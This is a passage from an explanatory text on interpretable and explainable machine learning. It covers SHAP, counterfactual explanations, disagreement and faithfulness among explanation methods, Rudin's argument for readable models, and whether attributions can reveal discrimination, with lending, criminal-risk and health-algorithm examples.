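Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to models under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the prediction for one applicant and the average prediction.

Let *v*(*S*) be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

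φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in it. This is the average change in the prediction on learning input *i*, over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways. The average prediction is 60 percent for all the lender's applicants, 35 percent for those with low incomes, and 45 percent for those with high debt.

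| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 → 35, or −25 | 35 → 10, or −25 |
| Debt first | 45 → 10, or −35 | 60 → 45, or −15 |
| Average | **−30** | **−20** |

The two values add up to −50, the difference between the applicant's 10 percent and the average of 60 percent. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that a missing input gets no credit. The second is that an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs are.

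The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs, because 20 inputs already form more than a million sets. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample of these sets. KernelSHAP, for example, uses LIME's regression with the weights that Shapley's theory requires. For tree-based models, a fast method can compute the values exactly.

### Counterfactual explanations

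A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision, without assigning each input a share of the outcome. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This explanation does not require her to understand the model or the lender to reveal it.

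Finding the explanation means searching for the record *x*′ that is closest to the applicant's record *x* and gets the desired output *y*′. Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

and increase λ until the model's output is close enough to *y*′. The second term, *d*, measures the distance between the two records. They suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Suppose an applicant could get the loan by earning £15,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the search returns the change in income. Measured in plain pounds, the change in debt would be closer.

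The choice of distance measure can determine whether the answer makes sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what changes to the inputs would have produced an average prediction for a student with a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. Using the ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, although such averages normally stop at about 4. When they adjusted for how much each input varies, it returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

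A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. The refused applicant in the two-input example would reach 80 percent with a good income and 60 percent with low debt, so either change would get her the loan. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may involve something they cannot change.

### Why the methods disagree

For that applicant, LIME attributes between −50 and −70 points to income, income's Shapley value is −30, and a counterfactual might mention only her debt. None of these results is wrong, because each method computes something different. LIME estimates how her score changes when her record changes slightly, Shapley values compare her with the average applicant, and a counterfactual gives one way to cross the lender's cut-off. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every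 attribution depends on choices like these, and that most disagreements between methods result from them and reveal little about the model.

Even the Shapley value is ambiguous, because it depends on how the method fills in inputs it treats as unknown. Suppose a different model ignores postcodes and predicts an 80 percent chance of repayment for people with good incomes and 20 percent for those with low incomes. Half of all applicants have low incomes, but in one postcode 80 percent do. A refused applicant has a low income and lives in that postcode. If the method fills in unknown inputs at random from the whole population, her postcode has a Shapley value of zero, because changing it never changes the output. If it fills them in from people who share her known inputs, learning her postcode lowers the expected prediction from 50 to 32 percent, and the postcode accounts for −9 of the −30 points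 between the average prediction and hers. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, but their approximations commonly use the first. An analyst checking whether a lender relies on postcodes could therefore get either answer, depending on the version used.

Explanation methods often disagree in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and another in which it counted against refusal. The researchers also trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS risk labels from seven facts about each defendant, and compared six explanation methods on it. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two ranked the facts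 in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. In 86 percent of responses to a separate study, practitioners either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Explanations can also change with how the data is represented. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a classifier fixed and converted exact ages into age bands. The predicted class changed in fewer than 6 percent of cases. But in 45 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so it was more dependable here than the values themselves. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel ran it repeatedly on the same case.

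Rankings of inputs by importance can also be unreliable. For a credit-risk model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh, although the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs.

*XALIGN* (2026) presents the results of several explanation methods side by side and treats agreement between them as evidence. In one credit dataset, three methods agreed about how age affected the youngest applicants, but only two found a clear effect for several older groups. Comparing methods this way shows readers where to be careful, but agreement can't prove that an explanation is right, because the methods may share the same mistake.

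### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Researchers have no correct explanation of a black box to compare it with, so they test the explanation's consequences. If income is the most important input according to the explanation, for example, removing it should change the output more than removing any other input. Keeping only the inputs in the explanation should leave the output almost unchanged.

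A record with its income blanked out may differ from anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the record is unusual, whether or not income was important. Researchers can avoid this by removing the input from all the data and retraining the model, but that is slow, and it tests a new model instead of the one that made the decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of changing the inputs and that the model's training covered inputs changed in that way.

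Another test replaces the numbers inside a trained network with random ones. If an explanation stays the same afterward, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting parts of images, failed this test. Passing the test is only weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, since an explanation can depend on the network and still misdescribe it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

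Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, addressed the lack of a known correct ranking by creating artificial data that had one. Each record had 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Katakam trained neural networks on these records and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| How the inputs produce the outcome | Rank correlation, LIME | Rank correlation, SHAP | Credit to irrelevant inputs, LIME | Credit to irrelevant inputs, SHAP |
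|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 0.70 | 0.64 | 17% | 16% |
| Along curves | 0.36 | 0.51 | 62% | 41% |
| In combination with each other | 0.23 | 0.47 | 63% | 50% |

LIME did well when the true relationship was linear, as expected of a method that fits linear models. In the last task, it gave 63 percent of the credit to inputs that had no effect on the outcome. An even split across all 20 inputs would have given them 70 percent. People use black-box models mainly when they expect curved relationships and interactions between inputs, which is where LIME's explanations were worst.

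The test has two weaknesses. First, Katakam was also proposing a new method, which came first on most of the measures. Second, the "true" ranking came from the formula that generated the data, whereas a faithful explanation should describe the network, including anything it learned wrongly. The networks had fitted even the noise in their training data, so explanations that credited irrelevant inputs may have been partly right. On two real datasets, five methods scored almost the same on a test that removed the top inputs and retrained the model. But that test averages over thousands of people, so it is weak evidence about whether any one person's explanation is right.

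### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin concludes that institutions should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable copy that could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, a person reading it cannot know whether her case is in the other 10 percent.

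Even if an explanation model matches every output of the original model, it may compute them differently. A model of rearrest may use only age and criminal record, but because both are correlated with race, a separate model that uses race could predict its outputs fairly well. Using the second model to explain the first could lead someone to conclude that a person was rated high risk because she is Black, even though the first model did not use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores. Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates, which did not require a model of how COMPAS works.

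She also points out practical problems with COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype one percent of them, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A judge may also not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and so cannot tell how much to adjust for it. With a readable score, the judge could see that this factor was missing.

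Rudin argues that black boxes are not necessarily more accurate than interpretable models, although greater accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. When the data form a table of meaningful inputs, such as age, income or prior arrests, she often finds no significant difference between complex and simple models. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most one percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results to find and correct errors in the data.

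In Rudin's best-known example, the short CORELS list predicts rearrest in Broward County about as well as COMPAS. But Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that the secret formula brought no gain in accuracy, but not how accurate a complex machine-learning model could be. Vidal and Ferry find in a 2026 survey that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where combinations of many trees still dominate. This limits Rudin's claim without refuting it, because additive models are more flexible than single trees, as the pneumonia case showed. An institution can find out whether a complex model is more accurate on its own data by training both a complex and an interpretable one.

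Rudin proposes requiring that comparison. Her stronger proposal would legally forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data, to explain why simple models are so often about as accurate as complex ones. If the best model's error rate is *e*, the set contains every model with an error rate of at most *e* + ε, where ε is the loss of accuracy the user will accept.

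Suppose one model predicts 702 of 1,000 test cases correctly and another predicts 698. The margin of error on each result is nearly three percentage points, so the test cannot show which model is better. With limited and noisy data, a huge number of models may be this close in accuracy, forming what is called a Rashomon set. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains some models that simpler ones can approximate, and so some that people can read. Different methods often perform almost equally well on the same table of data, which suggests to her that large Rashomon sets are common.

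Rudin presents this argument from probability as a theory. It gives no guarantee for a particular dataset, and even if a readable model exists, finding it can be very hard. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, but Vidal and Ferry note that the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The Rashomon set also means that accuracy alone cannot justify using one model instead of another. The two models above could disagree about as many as 600 of the 1,000 people, if they never made the same mistake. A person's result may then depend on which of several equally accurate models the institution happened to choose. Vidal and Ferry see the set as an opportunity to choose a model for other qualities with little loss of accuracy. Rudin's reasoning does not imply that the most readable model in the set will also be the fairest.

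### Images, text and the meaning of "interpretable"

The argument about tables does not carry over to photographs, scans or free text. A single pixel or letter means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would neither work well nor help anyone. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks perform far better on images, but argues that engineers can still build some interpretability into them. She describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues based it on. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a viewer can see which two patches it matched but not why. Rudin similarly criticises heat maps, which show the part of an image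 a network focuses on but not what it does with that part.

Post hoc explanations are more useful for finding faults, because an explanation does not have to be right about every case to reveal that a model is using something absurd. For example, researchers discovered that a neural network reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of machine. Rudin says that even an explained black box would have revealed this.

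Whether the bird classifier is interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means. Zachary Lipton's 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is usually cited for the view that the term covers several distinct ideas. For example, it could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation by hand, or only that they can understand what each part is for. Rudin agrees that no single definition can suit every purpose and wants each field to set its own. Leblanc (2023) goes further in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* and calls interpretability an opinion, since two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether they understand it.

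That makes Rudin's stronger proposal difficult to enforce, because a company could dispute whether the rival model is interpretable. This is less of a problem for tabular data, where Vidal and Ferry find general agreement that rules, scores and trees are understandable if they are short. Few people would dispute that the four-line CORELS list is understandable, for example.

Leblanc also argues that people need not choose between readable models and explanations. The CORELS list is readable, but it does not show which past cases shaped its rules, or how a defendant's record would have to differ to change the prediction. A person can work out the required differences from the list, and a program can do so for a larger readable model. Such an explanation is much safer than one for a black box, because anyone who doubts it can check it against the model.

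## Can explanations reveal discrimination?

Researchers often recommend explanations as a way to make decisions fairer as well as easier to understand. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles that connect the two and found seven recurring claims. They attach caveats to all of them:

| Explanations are supposed to... | Main caveat |
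|---|---|
| help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can understand a model completely and still find it unfair. |
| let people report whether a model is fair | A low attribution for race does not show that groups get equal results. |
| let people trace the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about which group differences are unjust. |
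| let people correct unfairness | Removing patterns specific to one group can make predictions worse for that group. |
| help people judge whether a model is fair | Explanations can mislead people, even when the provider means well. |
| make people feel that decisions are fair | That feeling is only appropriate if the decisions are fair. |
| let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Popular methods do not give people the information they need for this. |

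Deck and her colleagues found the literature very optimistic and often vague about which explanation method would produce which kind of fairness, and for whom. Some of the claims are about how people react, and only experiments with people can settle those. Whether explanations can detect, trace or correct unfairness in a model is partly a mathematical question, and one good mathematical argument supports the optimistic view.

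### Splitting a gap between groups

A person's Shapley values add up to her score, apart from a constant that is the same for everyone. This also holds for averages. If φᵢ is the attribution for input *i*, then

average score in A − average score in B = Σ (average φᵢ in A − average φᵢ in B).

Each input therefore gets a share of the gap between the groups. Suppose a lender calculates a score as 0.20 + 0.006 × income in thousands of pounds + 0.02 × years at one address. In a linear model like this, an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the overall average for that input. The overall average cancels out when we compare groups, so an input's share is its weight times the difference between the group averages.

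| | Average in A | Average in B | Difference | Weight | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Years at one address | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | | 0.12 |

Income and address each account for half of the 0.12 gap, but this doesn't establish whether either half is unfair. The lender can defend using income because it affects whether a borrower can afford the repayments. That defence is weaker if the records understate group B's income, or if employers underpay its members. Years at one address might indicate reliability, or might only reflect landlords offering group B shorter leases. To find out, the lender would have to check whether recent movers default more often than longer-term residents with the same income, and whether this holds in both groups.

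The same method works for some other fairness measures. For example, an analyst studying equal opportunity would average only over people who repaid their loans.

In the SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, Lundberg tried this method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Their true risk of default did not depend on sex, so any gap in predicted risk between men and women had to come from an error he had introduced. When he understated women's incomes, their predicted risk rose, and the method correctly attributed the gap to reported income. But he notes that it would also have attributed the gap to income if women had really earned less. The lender should correct the records in the first case, but in the second it has to decide how to treat a real difference.

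Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to trace. Lundberg next left some of the women's defaults out of the records. This produced no noticeable gap at first, because none of the model's four inputs was related to sex. He then added a score for purchases of a certain brand, which was higher for women. The model used the score as a proxy for sex and reproduced the error in the default records. The split attributed the resulting gap to the purchase score, although the purchase records were accurate.

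Splitting the gap into shares was most useful when two errors cancelled out. Lundberg combined missing defaults, which made women look safer, with understated job histories, which made them look riskier. The overall gap disappeared, so comparing average scores would not have revealed the errors, but the split still showed two large shares in opposite directions. A woman who never bought the brand was worse off, because the model underrated her job history and she didn't get the offsetting benefit.

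Lundberg could tell the two errors apart by adding sex to the inputs. The share previously assigned to purchases moved to sex, while the share assigned to job history stayed there. He inferred that the purchases share came from bad outcome records and the job history share from a bad input. That inference depends on knowing that the true default risk was the same for both sexes. With real data, a share assigned to sex could also reflect a real difference in default rates.

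Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, developed a related method and applied it to a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They calculated how much each input contributed to the model's accuracy and how much to the gap between men and women. Marital status contributed the most to accuracy but also accounted for a large part of the gap. The researchers suggest weighing the two contributions when deciding whether an input is legitimate. This helps a team decide what to investigate first, but if the recorded outcomes are unfair, an input can improve accuracy by reproducing the unfairness.

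All these calculations require running the model on altered records. That may be impossible if the model is secret, and it isn't enough if a person makes the final decision. For such cases, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes estimating each input's potential contribution from past inputs and decisions alone.

### When race has no weight

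A quicker test is to look only at the attribution for the protected attribute, such as race. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes that a model violates demographic parity if the average size of the SHAP value for race is significantly above zero. Deck and colleagues argue that a low attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness, so a value near zero does not guarantee demographic parity.

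A model can give sex an attribution of zero and still produce different predictions for men and women, as Begley and colleagues' census model shows. They retrained the model until changing a person's sex had no effect on the output, so sex correctly had an attribution of zero. But the gap between men and women in the average predicted chance of a high income only fell from 0.193 to 0.184, and the new model made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98 percent of people. Marital status and an input called "relationship", which has values such as "husband" and "wife", served as proxies for sex and now accounted for larger shares of the gap.

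Because the shares must add up to the gap, shifting the model's reliance from sex to proxies could not make the total smaller. This safeguard does not come from the explanation, since the total is the difference in results between the groups, which anyone can calculate from the predictions and each person's sex.

*FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a similar result for race on the same census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received the favourable prediction 56 percent as often as the other.

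A model can also give groups equal results when a protected attribute has a high attribution. Begley and colleagues trained a version of their model to give men and women similar results. That version used sex to come close to demographic parity, with the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly offsetting those of marital status and the other inputs.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a case in which even the versions of SHAP that can give credit to an input the model ignores fail to reveal a disparity between groups. Suppose applicants score −2, −1, 1 or 2 on a test, with a quarter of them at each score. Everyone with −2 or 2 belongs to group A, and everyone with −1 or 1 belongs to group B. An employer's model uses only the test score. The average score is zero in both groups, so learning an applicant's group never changes the expected prediction,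 and the group's Shapley value is zero in every version. If the employer hires everyone who scores above 1.5, it will hire half of group A and nobody from group B. Splitting the gap in average scores would not reveal this disparity either, because there is no gap, so the only way to see it is to compare the decisions.

Mougan and colleagues also prove that the quick test works for a linear model if all the inputs, including the protected attribute, are statistically independent of each other. Real records about people hardly ever meet this condition.

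*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that looking for proxies among a model's most important inputs is unreliable when a proxy is strongly correlated with a legitimate input that predicts about equally well. If postcode and income are such a pair, the trained model may rely on either one. Postcode might rank third in one model and eighth in another that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. For pairs like this, an audit of a single model flags the proxy about half the time. The proposed remedy is to train many models and combine their attributions, which requires access to the training process.

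The first audit may still be right that the first model relies on postcode. But an audit that finds no discrimination in one version gives little reassurance about the next, even if the lender trains it on the same data.

Large attributions are also a poor guide to which individuals were harmed. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that separates proxies from qualifications, changes the proxies, and checks whether the decision changes. In its evaluation, the size of the attributions alone did not identify the decisions that bias had changed. This makes sense because a proxy can lower a weak candidate's score by many points without changing the result, while a few points can be enough to reject a borderline candidate. However, someone must first decide which inputs are proxies and which are qualifications, as the lender had to do with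 income and years at one address.

### Equal results for different reasons

Comparing results can also miss discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that half of each group could do well. The employer's model selects the 50 men with the highest test scores and the 50 women who have no children. By coincidence, 40 of the 50 people selected in each group can do the job. Both sexes then have a selection rate of 50 percent, false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent, and a positive predictive value of 80 percent. The model satisfies every group fairness criterion based on the confusion matrix, but it rejects all women with children, including the 10 who could do the job, regardless of their test scores.

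Anyone who could read the model would see the problem at once. Faithful attributions would show it too, since having children would affect only women's results. In cases like this, an explanation can reveal discrimination that group statistics cannot.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call this kind of unfairness procedural bias. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their protected group, and both get the loan. But the model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and gives the other more credit for income, so the first would be refused sooner if her debts grew.

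Mougan and colleagues propose a test for such differences. They calculate attributions for everyone, then train a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions alone. If the second model does no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), they conclude that the original model treats the groups equally. They prove that a model whose attributions are independent of group membership also satisfies demographic parity. However, a model can satisfy demographic parity even when its attributions depend on group membership, as the hiring example shows.

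The test can also flag models that few people would object to. Suppose an employer scores applicants by adding up points for experience and a skills exam. Older applicants do better on experience and younger ones do better on the exam, but their totals have the same distribution. The second model could easily predict an applicant's age group from the attributions, so the employer would fail the test even though it applied the same formula to everyone. The test detects when groups succeed or fail for different reasons, but a person still has to judge whether those reasons are bad.

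Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc explanations can never certify that a model reasons fairly, because data alone cannot establish whether a protected attribute causes a difference in reasoning. An explanation can still reveal an objectionable reason, which someone can confirm by changing the input and rerunning the model. An explanation in which nothing looks wrong is much weaker evidence. Deck and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers made explanations misrepresent a model's reliance on attributes such as race.

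### The health algorithm that predicted cost

In one of the best-documented cases of racial bias in a working algorithm, race was not an input and the predictions were accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for special care programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

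The researchers obtained records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

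Outsiders can rarely examine such a tool closely, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict. They also had medical records showing what happened to the patients, so they could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

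To estimate the effect on enrolment, the study simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation assumes, as health systems generally do, that the sickest patients should get the places, but the study did not measure who would benefit most.

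The cause was the outcome the algorithm predicted. Its developers had used the total cost of a patient's care in the following year to represent her need for care. As a prediction of cost, the score was close to calibrated for both races. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

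Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models in the same way, again without race, to predict different outcomes. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 percent:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
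| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2 percent.

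The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

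Attributions would probably not have found this fault. Race wasn't an input, so an ordinary list of attributions would not have included it, and earlier costs and diagnoses would have looked like sensible reasons for putting someone in a programme for sick people. Splitting the gap in average scores would have meant analysing the wrong gap, because Black patients scored slightly higher on average (52nd percentile versus 50th). They were also overrepresented above the automatic cut-off, relative to their 11.9 percent share of the whole sample. Someone checking demographic parity might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

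Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by taking patients with equal scores and comparing them on an outcome that the algorithm had not been trained to predict. They could explain the bias because they knew that the algorithm predicted cost. This required a great deal of openness about the data and the target, but no account of how each input affected the score. A short, readable points score trained on cost would have had the same problem. A reader who saw "predicted cost" might have asked whether cost was the right target, but experts who knew that the algorithm predicted cost had not seen this as a fault. The Society of Actuaries, for example, measured the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

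### Using attributions to correct a model

Some researchers use attributions to change a model as well as to examine it. In one approach that Deck and colleagues describe, engineers use LIME to check whether a model relies on attributes such as race or sex. If it does, they train several models that each leave out some of the inputs, then combine those models.

Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, built attributions into the training itself. The authors, who work for the credit company Experian, imagine an outside auditor who tries to explain a lender's scores and checks how much group membership matters in the explanation. In one version of their method, the training program repeatedly fits a simple auditor's model to the scores:

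score = α + β*Z*,

where *Z* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The SHAP value of group membership for each person is then β × (*Z* − average *Z*). Training minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × *C* × (sum of the squared SHAP values),

where *C* puts the two parts on a similar scale and a larger λ gives more weight to fairness. The lender needs to know each person's group during training, but not when it makes a decision.

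Because *Z* is the only input in the auditor's model, β is the difference between the groups' average scores. For the lender with averages of 0.60 and 0.48, it would be 0.12. This version therefore penalises the whole gap, including any part that comes from proxies. If the auditor's model also included income and years at one address, those two inputs would explain the scores completely. β would then be zero, and the lender would pass even though the gap was still 0.12.

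Hickey and colleagues report fairer models on artificial, census and real credit data, but warn that satisfying the auditor does not, in general, guarantee equal results by the usual statistical measures. Even in the simple version, two groups with the same average score can have different approval rates, depending on the cut-off.

Balkir and co-authors, quoted by Deck and colleagues, suspect that these techniques can at best produce a "colourblind" model, one that ignores the protected attribute. Such a model has the same problem as one trained without race. The objection applies to methods that only reduce the attribution for race or sex, but not to the simple version of Hickey and colleagues' method, which targets the gap. Begley and colleagues' retrained census model shows how little reducing the attribution can achieve.

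Engineers could then remove the proxies, but it's hard to know where to stop. Kusner and Loftus discuss this problem in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole model might leave out ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect biased policing and plea bargaining. Since most data are biased in some way, researchers may have to choose between removing everything and keeping biased data.

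Removing information about groups can also make a model less fair, as in the example of the insurer and the red cars. Deck and colleagues give the example of a standardised test used to predict success at college. The same score may mean different things for different groups, because students with more money can pay for training and retake the test. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) concludes that treating equally able people from different groups alike may sometimes require reasons that include the protected attribute or its proxies.

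Begley and colleagues use attributions more modestly. They keep the original model and add a correction to its output, trained with an existing method that reduces the gap in results. They use the attributions only to describe this correction, not to train it. Because Shapley values are additive, the shares for the original model and the correction sum to the shares for the corrected model, so a team can see what the correction changed. On the census data, reducing the gap from 0.10 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the method. An auditor who looked only at the attribution for sex would wrongly judge the corrected model, which uses sex to offset other inputs, to be less fair than the model that ignored sex and left a gap of 0.184.

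## Does making a model simpler make it less fair?

An auditor can read the rules of a readable model directly instead of relying on attributions. But the usual way to make a model readable is to ignore some differences between people. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that, under certain assumptions, this makes a model both less fair and less accurate than it could be.

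### Pooling different people

In their definition, a simple rule sorts people into cells. People in the same cell share certain facts but can differ on others, and they all get the same score, which is the cell's true average. Small decision trees work this way, as does any rule that uses only a few of the available facts. The CORELS list for Broward County, for instance, makes the same prediction for a 40-year-old with four prior offences as for one with twenty. A rule counts as simple only if at least one cell contains people with different prospects.

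The proof rests on these assumptions:

- For someone who knows all the other facts about a person, learning her group does not change the prediction.
- Every combination of facts occurs in both groups.
- The better the prospects that go with a combination of facts, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one.
- No two sets of people have the same average prospects by coincidence.

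Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average prospects of the people it admits, and by its equity, which is the disadvantaged group's share of those people.

Suppose a college has 200 applicants, half from each group, and knows two facts about each of them:

| | High exam mark, strong essay | High mark, weak essay | Low mark, strong essay | Low mark, weak essay |
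|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of graduating | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Advantaged applicants | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Disadvantaged applicants | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

The college has 55 places and ignores the essays to keep its rule simple. The 100 applicants with high marks now form one cell, in which the average chance of graduating is 70 percent, and the college fills its places from this cell by lot. Ten disadvantaged applicants have both high marks and strong essays, but they can't benefit from their essays. If the college admitted those ten first and drew lots for the other 45 places, it could expect more graduates and more disadvantaged students:

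| How the college fills 55 places | Expected graduates | Places for disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 38.5 | 16.5 |
| Exam only, after admitting the ten | 39.5 | 20 |
| Exam and essay | 47.5 | 12 |
| Exam and group | 40.1 | 0 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every simple rule, there is a more complex one that is at least as efficient and equitable for any number of places. For some number of places, the more complex rule is strictly better on both measures.

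They also proved that simplicity creates an incentive to discriminate. When a college uses both exams and essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict who will graduate. When it ignores the essays, group does help. Among applicants with high exam marks, 73 percent of the advantaged would graduate but only 63 percent of the disadvantaged, because fewer of them wrote strong essays. A college that cares only about graduation would then give all 55 places to advantaged applicants. The same incentive arises for any group-blind rule that pools people with different prospects.

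Knowing an applicant's group can even predict whether they are qualified better than knowing whether they have a relevant skill. Suppose a job requires at least two of three skills, and each skill occurs independently in 90 percent of advantaged applicants and 10 percent of disadvantaged ones. The groups are the same size, and an employer wants to hire half of all applicants but may check only one fact about each. If it hires everyone with a particular skill, 91 percent of its hires will be qualified, compared with 97 percent if it hires everyone in the advantaged group.

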